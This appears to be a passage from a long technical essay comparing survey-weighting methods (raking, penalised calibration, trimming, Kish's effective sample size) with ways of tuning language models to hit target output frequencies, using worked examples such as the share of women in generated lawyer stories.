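$$D(p \,\|\, p_\lambda) = D(p \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\lambda \cdot \phi(y)] + \ln Z$$

Here $p_\lambda$ is the tilt. In the lawyer experiment, each story about a woman earns a reward of 1.52 and every other story earns 0, and the penalty for distance from the base model has a coefficient of exactly 1. The method has no $\rho$ to choose, but it depends on a good estimate of $\lambda$, which is hard to get when a feature is rare or there are many targets. Khalifa and colleagues trained towards the same tilt but used the divergence in the other direction, $D(p_\lambda \,\|\, p)$, which becomes large when the model rarely writes texts that are common under the tilt. All three procedures reduced the imbalance in the lawyer experiment, by different amounts.

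### Why ordinary reward training overshoots

So reward training can match a target frequency if the reward and penalty are the right size, but in preference tuning, developers choose those sizes for other reasons.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which turns rewards into the chance that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

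If 60% of raters prefer A, the two rewards differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Developers then maximise the average reward minus $\beta\, D(p \,\|\, p_0)$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The solution is once more a tilt of the base model, with the reward divided by $\beta$ in the exponent. With a base model that is evenly split and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of A are

$$e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

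and A makes up about 98% of the answers. Reproducing the raters' 60% would have taken a coefficient of 0.405. A $\beta$ of 0.1 supplies ten times that.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule: training raises the population's preference to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplies it by the base model's probability. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With an even base model, the majority answer then gets these shares:

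| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The column for $\beta = 1$ works only because the base model starts from an even split. In the lawyer example, the base model produces 18% women. If raters have no preference, the rewards are equal and the share stays at 18% whatever $\beta$ is. If 60% of raters prefer the stories about women, the share becomes 25% with a $\beta$ of 1 and 93% with a $\beta$ of 0.1. A $\beta$ of about 0.27 would give 50% here, but not for any profession that starts from a different share.

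Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named the extreme outcome preference collapse: tuning leaves minority preferences with almost no probability. Their derivation assumes a base model that already gives one answer nearly all the probability. The other answers then start close to zero, and multiplying by any moderate reward leaves them there. They drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model very often gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which usually makes a longer response far less likely than a shorter one. This imbalance is between particular wordings, though, and an opinion can be worded in a great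 many ways, so the 60/40 calculation is the more direct threat to matching a target for opinions.

The calculation describes the model that results if training reaches its optimum. Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between the base model and that optimum. As Xiao and colleagues point out, this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the optimum itself is biased.

### Proposed corrections

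Researchers have blamed each half of the training objective for the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the average reward. The formula supports the second account in one respect, because with no penalty A would get everything, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse. But a larger penalty isn't a cure either, because it pulls the answers back towards the base model's proportions. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion that fits both accounts. They find that the type of KL penalty helps determine which distribution is optimal, and that under common settings, such as a small coefficient, this distribution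 is itself concentrated. On their account, a training run that collapses may have optimised its objective as intended.

Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs with one coefficient. It favours varied output, and it favours output that the base model finds likely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own coefficient, $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness to the base model. If a share $s$ of raters prefers an answer, its probability becomes proportional to

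$$p_0^{\,\beta/\alpha}\; s^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ avoids exaggerating the raters' shares, and a small $\beta$ keeps the base model's influence low. In the lawyer example, if the raters are indifferent and $\beta$ is 0.1, the share of women would be 46%, whereas standard training leaves it at 18%.

In practice they got the best results somewhere between the standard setting and full proportionality, because quality fell as $\alpha$ rose. One explanation they offer is that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data, and much of that disagreement may be random error. This matters for any attempt to match raters, because if 40% of them chose B by mistake, a model that gives B 40% of the time reproduces those mistakes, and exaggerating the majority is a sensible way to correct them. A preference share alone isn't enough to tell whether the minority chose by mistake or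 had a different preference.

Xiao and colleagues remove the base model from the objective and reward variety with a coefficient of exactly 1, which they prove is necessary to match the reward model's preferences. Applied directly, this badly degraded the text. Most strings of words are nonsense that no rater ever scored, and without the base model, little prevents the trained model from producing them. Perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was above 2,300 for the small model OPT-1.3B, against about 7 with standard training. Their revised version applies the new rule only to responses that are reasonably likely under the base model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, while perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Although the method rewards variety, the output as a whole was less varied than after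 standard training.

Other proposals directly change the distribution that training leads to. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, defines a target distribution with several peaks and trains the model towards it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which works like the starting weights in a survey. It divides an output's reward by the output's current probability, which cancels the advantage that common outputs have from appearing more often in training. The outputs' frequencies then settle in proportion to their rewards.

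Of these methods, only the tilt takes the target frequency as an input. The others aim for whatever proportions the rewards imply, so they suit a developer who wants to match the raters but are of little use for achieving parity among lawyers.

### Where the comparison breaks

Once a survey is over, a pollster can't add people to a cell with only two respondents, but a developer can generate more text from a model. If a kind of story makes up 1% of the output, 10,000 drafts will contain about 100 of them, and generating them takes only computing time. Training complicates this advantage, because most methods learn from what the model currently writes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* describes the resulting feedback loop for problems whose answers a program can check.

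A type of solution with a small early lead turns up more often, so it is reinforced more and its lead grows. This 2026 paper also shows why the loss is hard to reverse: as a type becomes rare, it stops appearing in the training batches, and its influence on the next update shrinks towards zero. Survey weighting differs in that respondents stay in the file whatever their weight.

Each survey respondent also has a separate weight, whereas a language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters. Smith and colleagues trained one small set of added parameters for all their professions. There may be no setting of those parameters that produces the exact tilt, so everything else is no longer guaranteed to keep its proportions, and training on lawyers can change stories about professions that nobody targeted.

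A model that can't represent the ideal can also end up far from it because a smaller $\beta$ favours a few safe outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The ideal keeps the three valid outputs in their base proportions. One candidate comes close to those proportions but is valid only 93% of the time. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. In this example, the second candidate scores higher once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, which is within the usual range.

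A survey describes one population, but a language model has a different distribution for every prompt, so Smith and colleagues computed a separate loss for each profession and added them up. A single target across all prompts would let errors cancel, as they can between subgroups of a population. If women made up 10% of the lawyers and 90% of the nurses, the overall figure could still be 50%. Each target needs its own coefficient, which is 2.20 for these lawyers and −2.20 for these nurses. Users can write any prompt, so most prompts will never have their own target.

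Finally, respondents usually report their own sex and education, while the features of a generated text have to be judged by a classifier, and the tilt amplifies its errors. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the stories about women lawyers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If women feature in 18% of the stories, it flags 20% of them, and a fifth of those flags are wrong. The tilt raises the probability of every flagged story by the same factor until flagged stories make up half the output, so a fifth of the flags are still wrong. The classifier now flags 50% of the stories, but the true share about women is 41%. Correcting the 50% with the original error rates would give 53%, which is even further off, because the tilt has raised the rate of false flags among stories about men from 5% to 17%. To find the true share, someone has to check a fresh sample of stories from the tuned model.

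## What happens when targets conflict

Every result so far assumes that some distribution meets all the targets at once. When none does, each step of raking still produces weights. For two variables, mathematicians know exactly how those weights behave as raking continues.

### A sample with one empty cell

Suppose a survey's respondents are split equally among three cells: women with a degree, women without one, and men with a degree. No man without a degree answered. Suppose also that men and people without a degree each make up a share $t$ of the population.

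Every man in the sample has a degree, so the men and the people without a degree don't overlap. Their weighted shares can't add up to more than 100%, so weights can meet both targets only if $t$ is 50% or less. Brossard and Leuridan prove a general test of this kind for two variables. The targets conflict if there is a set of categories of one variable and a set of categories of the other such that no respondent belongs to both sets and their target shares add up to more than 100%. If no such pair of sets exists, some weights meet the targets, at least in the limit.

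Raking behaves differently below, at and above the 50% boundary. The table shows how many percentage points one margin is from its target just after raking adjusts the other margin.

| Target for men and for no degree | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.0 | Fast convergence |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 | Slow convergence |
| 66.7% | 33.4 | 33.3 | Endless alternation |

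At 40%, the gap shrinks by at least a third at every step. Convergence is this fast whenever some table meets the targets and has people in exactly the same cells as the sample.

When the targets for men and for people without a degree are both 50%, the two groups fill the whole population, so the weighted share of women with a degree must be zero. Raking only multiplies weights by positive factors, so it can't reduce that share from a third to zero in a finite number of steps. After $n$ steps the gap is $1/(2n+2)$. *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009) gives a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a limit of 75 cycles as examples of stopping rules. With those settings a program would report failure here, because reaching the tolerance takes 250 cycles of two steps each.

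At 66.7%, the targets are one-third women and two-thirds men, and one-third with a degree and two-thirds without.

| | Women, degree | Women, no degree | Men, degree | Men, no degree | All women | All with degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Cycle 1, sex | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Cycle 1, education | 6.7 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 73.3 | 33.3 |
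| Cycle 2, sex | 3.0 | 30.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| Cycle 2, education | 1.4 | 66.7 | 31.9 | 0 | 68.1 | 33.3 |
| Limit after sex steps | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Limit after education steps | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Raking ends up switching between the last two tables forever. Whichever variable it adjusted last matches its target exactly, while the other is at 66.7%, the same as before any weighting. Women with a degree, a third of the respondents, have lost all their influence.

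This failure is easy to miss because the most recently adjusted margin matches its target perfectly. The weights at the end of each full cycle also converge, so a program that compares only those weights will stop as if it had succeeded. Starting with education instead of sex leads to the same two tables, but the cycle then ends on the other one.

Researchers had suspected this behaviour for some time before Gietl and Reffel (2012) proved, in *Accumulation Points of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure*, that raking on two variables has at most two limits, one for the odd steps and one for the even steps. They found the main argument in a 1984 paper by Csiszár and Tusnády, which nobody had applied to raking. If no table has both the right sex ratio and the right education shares, raking ends up alternating between two tables, one that matches each target, that are as close as possible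 in KL divergence. Brossard and Leuridan then worked out how to find the two limits from the targets and the pattern of empty cells.

### From conflict to extreme weights

If men without a degree make up only 1% of the sample, with 33% in each of the other three cells, the same targets of two-thirds men and two-thirds without a degree can still be met, because the two groups can overlap. Their target shares add up to 133%, so at least 33.3% of the weighted sample has to be men without a degree, and each of these men needs a weight of at least 33. Raking gives them a weight of 34. In a sample of 1,000, ten men would count as 343 people, and any estimate would depend heavily on their answers.

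If men without a degree made up 0.1% of the sample, the minimum weight would be 333. The minimum grows without limit as their share approaches zero, and if the sample contains none of them, no weight is large enough. A cap on the weights can make the targets conflict even when the sample does include such men. If they are 1% of the sample and the cap is 10, they can make up at most 10% of the weighted sample, so the two targets conflict if they add up to more than 110%. Whether targets conflict therefore depends on how large a weight the statistician will accept, as well as on who answered.

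### Where conflicting targets come from

Targets can contradict each other before anyone draws a sample, most simply when their sources disagree. If a table of adults by sex adds up to 1,000,000 and a newer table by age adds up to 1,020,000, each age step in raking raises the total weight by 2% and each sex step lowers it again. Battaglia and colleagues warn that raking won't converge in this case if the convergence test compares absolute totals. Turning both tables into percentages solves that problem, but percentages can disagree too. If last year's table of education by sex implies that 40% of adults have a degree and this year's table of education by race implies 42%, no weights can match both.

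*Methods for Producing Consistent Control Totals for Benchmarking in Survey Sampling* (Flores Cervantes, 2013) describes how targets come to conflict in the California Health Interview Survey, which rakes to more than ten sets of targets with close to 1,000 cells. The survey covers people outside institutions, but the most detailed age tables also count people in group quarters. The state's population projections lack the "other" race category that the survey uses. Published totals go out of date, and the revised versions are usually less detailed.

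Targets for groups can also conflict with a target for the whole. Suppose a developer wants women to be 60% of the lawyers in stories for half of its users, 70% for the other half, and 50% overall. The first two targets fix the overall share at 65%. Changing the sizes of the two groups wouldn't help, because the overall share would still lie between 60% and 70%. Checking the targets in pairs would miss the conflict, because any two of them are compatible.

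A conflict between combinations can be harder to see. For example, a developer might want a model to write stories about a lawyer, a judge and a client, each either a man or a woman, with each pair of characters being of different sexes in 80% of stories. But at least two of the three characters must share a sex. At most two of the three pairs can therefore differ in any one story, so the three shares can average at most 66.7%. If two of the pairs meet the 80% target, the third pair can differ in at most 40% of stories.

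This conflict can't be detected from the margins, since each character can be a woman in exactly half of the stories under all three targets. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they combine overlapping two-way tables. Flores Cervantes's example uses sex by age, sex by group quarters, and age by group quarters. If all three tables come from one complete count, they must be compatible, because they describe the same real population. Tables from different sources may conflict, even when they agree on the distribution of each variable.

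Suppose the base model picks the sex of each of the three characters independently, with equal odds, and raking adjusts the lawyer–judge pair, then judge–client, then lawyer–client. Raking settles into a loop of three tables, one after each adjustment. At the end of each cycle, the lawyer and client differ in 80% of stories, the judge and client in 69%, and the lawyer and judge in 51%. The longer ago raking adjusted a pair, the further that pair is from its target.

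### What survey statisticians do about it

Flores Cervantes uses raking to make the targets consistent before weighting the sample. He estimates an unpublished table, such as age by sex for people outside group quarters, so that it agrees with the published ones. This requires an assumption about how the variables combine, because the published tables don't determine the missing one. The method resolves disagreements between sources, but it doesn't help with an empty cell, where the totals may be accurate and the problem is in the sample.

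The usual remedy for empty cells is to merge categories. Battaglia and colleagues suggest considering this for any category with less than about 2% of the sample or the population. *Optimization of Survey Weights under a Large Number of Conflicting Constraints* (Williams and Savitsky, 2019) shows how much merging a large survey can need. For the New England part of the 2014 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, statisticians proposed 267 targets and ended up using 196. They kept all 20 targets for single variables, 90 of the 95 for pairs of variables, and 86 of the 152 for combinations of three, including 12 of the 50 for state by age by race.

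At least ten of the losses were due to the pattern of respondents, including four categories in which nobody had answered. Limits on the weights explain some of the others. The statisticians had found the final list by trial and error, dropping or merging targets each time the calculation failed. Williams and Savitsky propose a procedure that chooses the targets automatically and meets more of them within the same limits. In the example with one empty cell, education has only two categories, so merging them would remove the education target.

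A tolerance band keeps every category but only requires each share to be within some distance of its target. The narrowest band that works is a useful measure of how serious a conflict is. It is 16.7 points for the sample with one empty cell, 13.3 points for the three characters and 7.5 points for the lawyers in two groups. Once a share is inside the band, the method has no reason to move it closer to the target, so the result usually stops at the edge nearest to the unweighted sample.

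Penalised calibration, also called ridge calibration, replaces the requirements with costs. Rao and Singh (1997), in *A ridge-shrinkage method for range-restricted weight calibration in survey sampling*, addressed the case where known totals conflict with limits on the weights. Longford (2024), in *Relaxed calibration of survey weights*, gives each target $k$ a priority $p_k$ and chooses the weights that minimise

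$$\sum_k p_k\,(\text{miss}_k)^2 + \text{a cost for moving and spreading out the weights}$$

There is exactly one solution, even when the targets conflict. Smith and colleagues' "relax" loss for generative models has the same structure, with KL divergence as the second penalty.

The two groups of users show how the priorities set the compromise. Give each group target a priority of 1, and ignore the cost of moving away from the starting point:

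| Priority of the overall target | First group (target 60%) | Second group (target 70%) | Overall (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.3% | 69.3% | 64.3% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The method has two drawbacks. No row meets any target exactly, and someone has to choose the priorities and defend them.

In a simulation for *Stability of relaxed calibration*, Longford (2026) drew samples of about 1,000 from a population of 120,000 and gave six variables ten times the priority of six others. Estimates typically missed their targets by around 40 for the first six and 375, roughly ten times as much, for the rest, compared with about 4,000 without calibration. The simulation shows that priorities steer the errors as intended, but it gives little evidence of how a real conflict would turn out, because these targets were not in conflict. In *Methodology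 and Theory for Design-Based Calibration of Low-Response Household Surveys*, Slud and Morris (2022) note that using such penalties to soften some constraints also lets a survey include more variables.

Multilevel calibration matches the margins exactly and penalises mismatches only in combinations of variables. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the margins priority because, they argue, single variables usually explain more of people's answers than combinations do. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the method approaches ordinary calibration to the margins. As the penalty grows, the method approaches full post-stratification, where that is possible. Matching the combinations more closely requires more uneven weights, which make the estimate less precise. For the 2016 Pew poll, Ben-Michael and colleagues chose a penalty strength that achieved 95% of the possible improvement in matching the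 combinations. Because the method allows mismatches only in combinations, it can't resolve a conflict between two margins, such as the one caused by the missing men.

Bayes-raking treats the totals as uncertain. Si and Zhou model each known total as a random count that varies around the true one, so a total of 10,000 people comes with a standard deviation of 100. For a cell with no respondents, they start by assuming that the population probably contains a few such people, then use the totals to revise that guess. The model could therefore estimate that a third of the population is men without a degree even if no such men responded, but it would have to predict their answers from those of other respondents. This gives the survey an estimate where raking gives none, but the estimate depends on the prediction model. Murray, Zheng, Aravkin and their co-authors (2024) also treat the totals as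 uncertain, and carry that uncertainty through to the final estimates. They wanted to adjust estimated deaths by race, county and cause to match state totals.

Another option is to change the algorithm. In *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, Du, Kurowicka and Cooke describe a variant of raking that has a fixed point even when the targets conflict. That point is a sensible result because it minimises a measure of information, but they did not prove that the variant always reaches it.

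### Predictions for tuning a model

A developer who tunes a model to one target, then to a second, is doing something close to raking. The model should therefore fit the most recent target best and drift from earlier ones. Drift after a single pass doesn't prove that the targets conflict, because raking produces it even when they are compatible, as in the earlier example with 100 respondents. Repeating the sequence shows whether they conflict, because the overall fit keeps improving with each cycle only if the targets are compatible. With the three characters above, a model that followed raking exactly would end each cycle at 51%, 69% and 80%. No published experiment seems to have tuned a model repeatedly to conflicting output shares and measured them after each stage.

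In the closest recent test, *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in turn, in both orders. They used Direct Preference Optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs for which the tuned model favours the preferred response more strongly than the base model did, so 50% means no change.

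On data about helpfulness and harmlessness, the second stage always eroded the first. Accuracy on harmlessness fell from 67.0% to 61.4% after training on helpfulness, and in the other order accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. But does an objective end up better off for coming last? The final accuracies for two of the four datasets allow a comparison:

| Objective | Trained first | Trained last |
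|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Harmlessness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| Verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |

Three of the four did two to four points better when trained last, and harmlessness did slightly better when trained first. In a third dataset, with a much stronger safety signal, training on helpfulness left accuracy on harmlessness almost unchanged (95.6% before, 95.9% after) and increased the model's average preference for the harmless responses.

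This experiment supports the prediction only weakly, and there was little reason to expect stronger support from it. Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses rather than counting what the model wrote. The helpfulness and harmlessness data share fewer than 1% of their prompts and contain no pair with opposite labels, so a single model could in principle satisfy both. The updates for the second objective were also nearly at right angles to those for the first, which suggests that the erosion came from indirect drift rather than direct conflict. Neither objective has a level that counts as too much, so it is a gain if training on another objective increases harmlessness, whereas raising the share of women above a 50% target would be an overshoot.

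The second prediction is that tuning with penalties gives a compromise that depends on the coefficients. The table for the two groups of users gives a specific version of this prediction, which a developer could test by training with several coefficients and comparing the shares. Smith and colleagues confirm part of the prediction in simulations, where the penalty coefficient controls the trade-off between closeness to the targets and closeness to the base model. The relax loss worked with up to 1,000 targets at once, but the reward loss was no longer well defined beyond about 30, because there may be no weights for its batch of base-model texts that meet so many targets exactly. However, their formulation assumes that some model meets all the targets, so they did not test the compromise between contradictory targets.

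Research on training with several rewards uses methods similar to the survey remedies. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies models that take a user's priorities among several objectives as an input, so that one model covers the whole range of trade-offs. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one objective while holding the others above a minimum, much like a one-sided tolerance band. On human preference data, its models with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the comparison methods on all objectives together. This work supports the idea that coefficients and minimums can steer a trade-off, but its objectives are average rewards, so it doesn't test whether output shares match their calculated values.

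The third prediction is that weighting can't increase behaviour that the base model never produces. An exponential tilt multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. Smith and colleagues' theorem therefore requires targets that some reweighting of the base model can reach. In practice a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the problem is rare behaviour, as with the 1% cell. If a behaviour appears in one response out of 100,000, a target of 50% needs a weight of 50,000, and a batch of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no examples, which would leave a developer computing weights from that batch with an empty cell.

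One test would be to choose a behaviour that is absent from the batch and compare two ways of making it more common. The first is to tune the model only on reweighted outputs. The second is to train it on a few written examples before this tuning, much as a survey team might find new respondents. Reweighting alone would fail in a survey, because no weight can raise a group with no respondents above zero. It might work in a language model, because the model's responses share parameters. Training it to write more women lawyers could also make it write more women judges, even if the batch contained none.

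## Extreme weights and the loss of effective sample size

Weights that meet every target can still make an estimate depend heavily on very few people. In the sample where men without a degree made up 1%, raking gave ten men the combined weight of 343. The survey statistician Leslie Kish set out the usual measure of the resulting loss of precision in his textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965).

### Kish's formula

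Suppose that $n$ respondents answer independently, that their answers have the same variance $\sigma^2$ whatever their weights, and that the weights are fixed numbers. The weighted mean multiplies respondent $i$'s answer by $w_i$ divided by the sum of the weights. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_w) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

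An unweighted mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = \frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} = 1 + CV^2$$

Here $CV$, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. When the weights average 1, the fraction is simply the average squared weight, which equals 1 plus the variance of the weights. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

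$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 50 respondents out of 1,000 shared all the weight equally, the formula would give 50.

In the raked table of 100 respondents, the squared weights add up to 118.8, so the effective sample size is 100² / 118.8, or about 84. In a batch of stories about lawyers, weighted to raise the share of women from 18% to 50%, the average squared weight is 0.18 × 2.78² + 0.82 × 0.61² = 1.69, so the effective sample size is 1 / 1.69, or about 59%, of the number of stories.

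| | Actual size | Largest weight | Design effect | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raked table | 100 | 1.7 | 1.19 | 84 |
| Survey on the proposed law | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 857 |
| Lawyer stories | 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.69 | 590 |
| Sample with 1% men without a degree | 1,000 | 34 | 12.4 | 81 |

The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. It rises by 9% in the raked table, by 30% for the lawyer stories, and by a factor of 3.5 in the last row. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out that at a design effect of 3, reweighting has used up two-thirds of the data-collection budget. Because the formula squares the weights, doubling a group's weight quadruples its contribution to the design effect.

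When everyone starts with the same weight, the linear method loses the least effective sample size of any method that matches the same targets, because the chi-square distance it minimises is then proportional to the variance of the weights. In the raked table the advantage is tiny, with an effective size of 84.3 against 84.1 for raking.

A loss of this kind is often worth accepting. Sarig and colleagues weighted a simulated sample of 1,000 people whose population had an average happiness score of 56.3. The design effect was 1.9 and the effective size 527, and the 95% confidence interval widened from 1.8 points to 2.4. But the estimate moved from 48.6 to 53.4, so the error shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9. (Neither interval contained the true score. A confidence interval allows for chance variation and leaves out whatever bias remains.)

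### When the formula misleads

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, but survey organisations weight by education because they expect answers to differ by education.

If support for the proposed law in the invented survey were instead 95% among people with a degree and 5% among people without one, the effective size by Kish's formula would still be 857, because the sample and its weights would not change. But the actual standard error of the weighted estimate would be 0.74 points, which a simple random sample would need about 4,400 people to match. Most of the chance error in a simple random sample would come from how many degree-holders happened to be in it. Weighting fixes their share at the known 40%, so the only remaining error comes from disagreement within each group, and there is very little of that in this example.

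Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, showed that weighting on a variable removes bias only if the variable predicts both who responds and what they answer. If it predicts the answers, weighting tends to reduce the variance. If it predicts only who responds, weighting increases the variance without removing any bias.

They checked this on simulated surveys with an average score of 26.4, drawing 1,000 samples for each case. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error for samples of 2,000 people of whom 52% responded.

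| Weighting variable predicts | Unweighted error | Weighted error | Weighted error by Kish's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response and answers, both strongly | 7.02 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Answers strongly, response weakly | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Response strongly, answers not at all | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Response weakly, answers not at all | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Part of the unweighted error in the second row is bias, but even without it the unweighted estimates would have a spread of 0.45, compared with 0.36 after weighting. The formula is accurate when the variable doesn't predict the answers, but in that case there is no reason to weight.

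Little and Vartivarian conclude that a weighting variable should above all predict the survey's answers, and that predicting response is useful but secondary. The same weights can therefore make one estimate in a survey more precise and another less precise. For each question, they tried using whichever mean, weighted or unweighted, had the lower estimated error. This kept all the gains in the first two rows, but in the third it lowered the error only from 0.70 to 0.62, because a single sample gives weak evidence about which mean is better.

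Kish's formula can also understate the standard error. In the sample with 1% men without a degree, suppose that half of those men support the law and 10% of everyone else does. The ten men's answers vary more than other people's, and they account for nearly all the sampling error. The formula gives a standard error of 4.7 points, but the real one is 5.5. The formula also leaves out the loss of effective sample size when answers are clustered, as when one rater supplies many of the judgements.

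### Trimming

Trimming caps the largest weights and spreads the excess over everyone else. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 2% of the 1,000 respondents, so each of its 20 members needs a weight of 10. In this group 60% support the law, compared with 40% of everyone else, so true support is 44%. The table shows several caps. "Total error" is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

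| Largest weight | Effective size | Bias (points) | Standard error | Total error | Total error with 10,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no cap) | 377 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 576 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 754 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 925 | −2.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 1,000 | −3.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

With 1,000 respondents, a mild cap improves the estimate slightly and a severe one makes it worse. With 10,000 respondents, any of these caps makes the estimate worse, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias. The best cap also depends on how much the group differs from everyone else: it is about 8 for a difference of 20 points and about 5 for a difference of 10 points. The statistician would have to estimate that difference from the 20 people whose answers are in doubt.

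Most surveys therefore use a trimming rule that does not depend on respondents' answers. *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias* (Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke, 2014) collects the rules used by several large surveys.

| Cap | Example |
|---|---|
| A multiple of the median weight | 3.5 times for public-school students and 4.5 times for private-school students in the US National Assessment of Educational Progress |
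| A multiple of the average weight | 4 times in the European Social Survey |
| A multiple of the weight that a perfectly executed design would have given | 3 times for schools and 4 times for students in PISA, the international school test |
| The median plus a multiple of the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the weights) | National Adult Tobacco Survey |
| A limit on each squared weight, relative to the average squared weight | 10 times the average in older rounds of the National Assessment |
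| Whichever cap gives the lowest estimated total error | Needs the answers, and a different cap for each question |

Others limit weights by percentile. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on consumer panels simulated by language models, sets weights below the 1st percentile or above the 99th to the nearer of those two limits.

Van de Kerckhove and her co-authors developed a trimming rule for an international survey of adult skills, in which the spread of the weights differed greatly between countries. Capping weights at a fixed multiple of the median could have trimmed many weights in one country and few in another, making comparisons less fair. They instead set each country's cap at the usual 3.5 times the median, multiplied by the square root of the country's design effect, so that countries with more uneven weights got a higher cap. In 11 countries, the choice between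 this rule and two common ones hardly mattered. Trimming moved average numeracy scores of around 250 by less than 0.1 and changed standard errors by less than 5%. But these surveys had aimed to give everyone an equal chance of selection, so few of their weights were extreme.

Potter and Zheng (2015), in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, show how trimming can make estimates worse. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 census tracts each, giving tracts with more people a higher chance of selection. The average design effect was 1.35, but one sample reached 23.8. Four trimming rules each lowered the average to about 1.22. Trimming reduced the error for three of the five quantities they estimated. It could increase the error when the weights were strongly related to the data, as with the number of residents aged 45 to 64. A small tract has a large weight and few such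 residents, so the weight times the count is nearly the same for every tract, which makes the untrimmed estimate very stable. Once the large weights are capped, these products are no longer nearly equal, and the estimate loses that stability.

Trimming also moves the sample away from its targets. In the table above, a cap of 7 leaves the group at 14% of the weighted sample. Statisticians often rake again after trimming, which works when other people in the same category can absorb the excess weight. If there is only one target and every member of the group needs a weight of 10 to meet it, raking again would restore the original weights. Meta's *balance* package can limit the overall design effect instead. With a limit of 2, for example, it compares several strengths of adjustment within that limit and keeps the one that brings the sample closest to the population.

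### The same formula in importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another, weighting each draw by the ratio of the two probabilities. Estimating the properties of a tilted model from a batch of base-model texts is importance sampling with weights $w(y) = p(y)/p_0(y)$. Let $\rho$ be the average squared weight under the base distribution, which Kish's design effect approaches as the batch grows. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) proves that for any feature with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the estimated average is at most $4\rho/N$ for a batch of $N$ draws.

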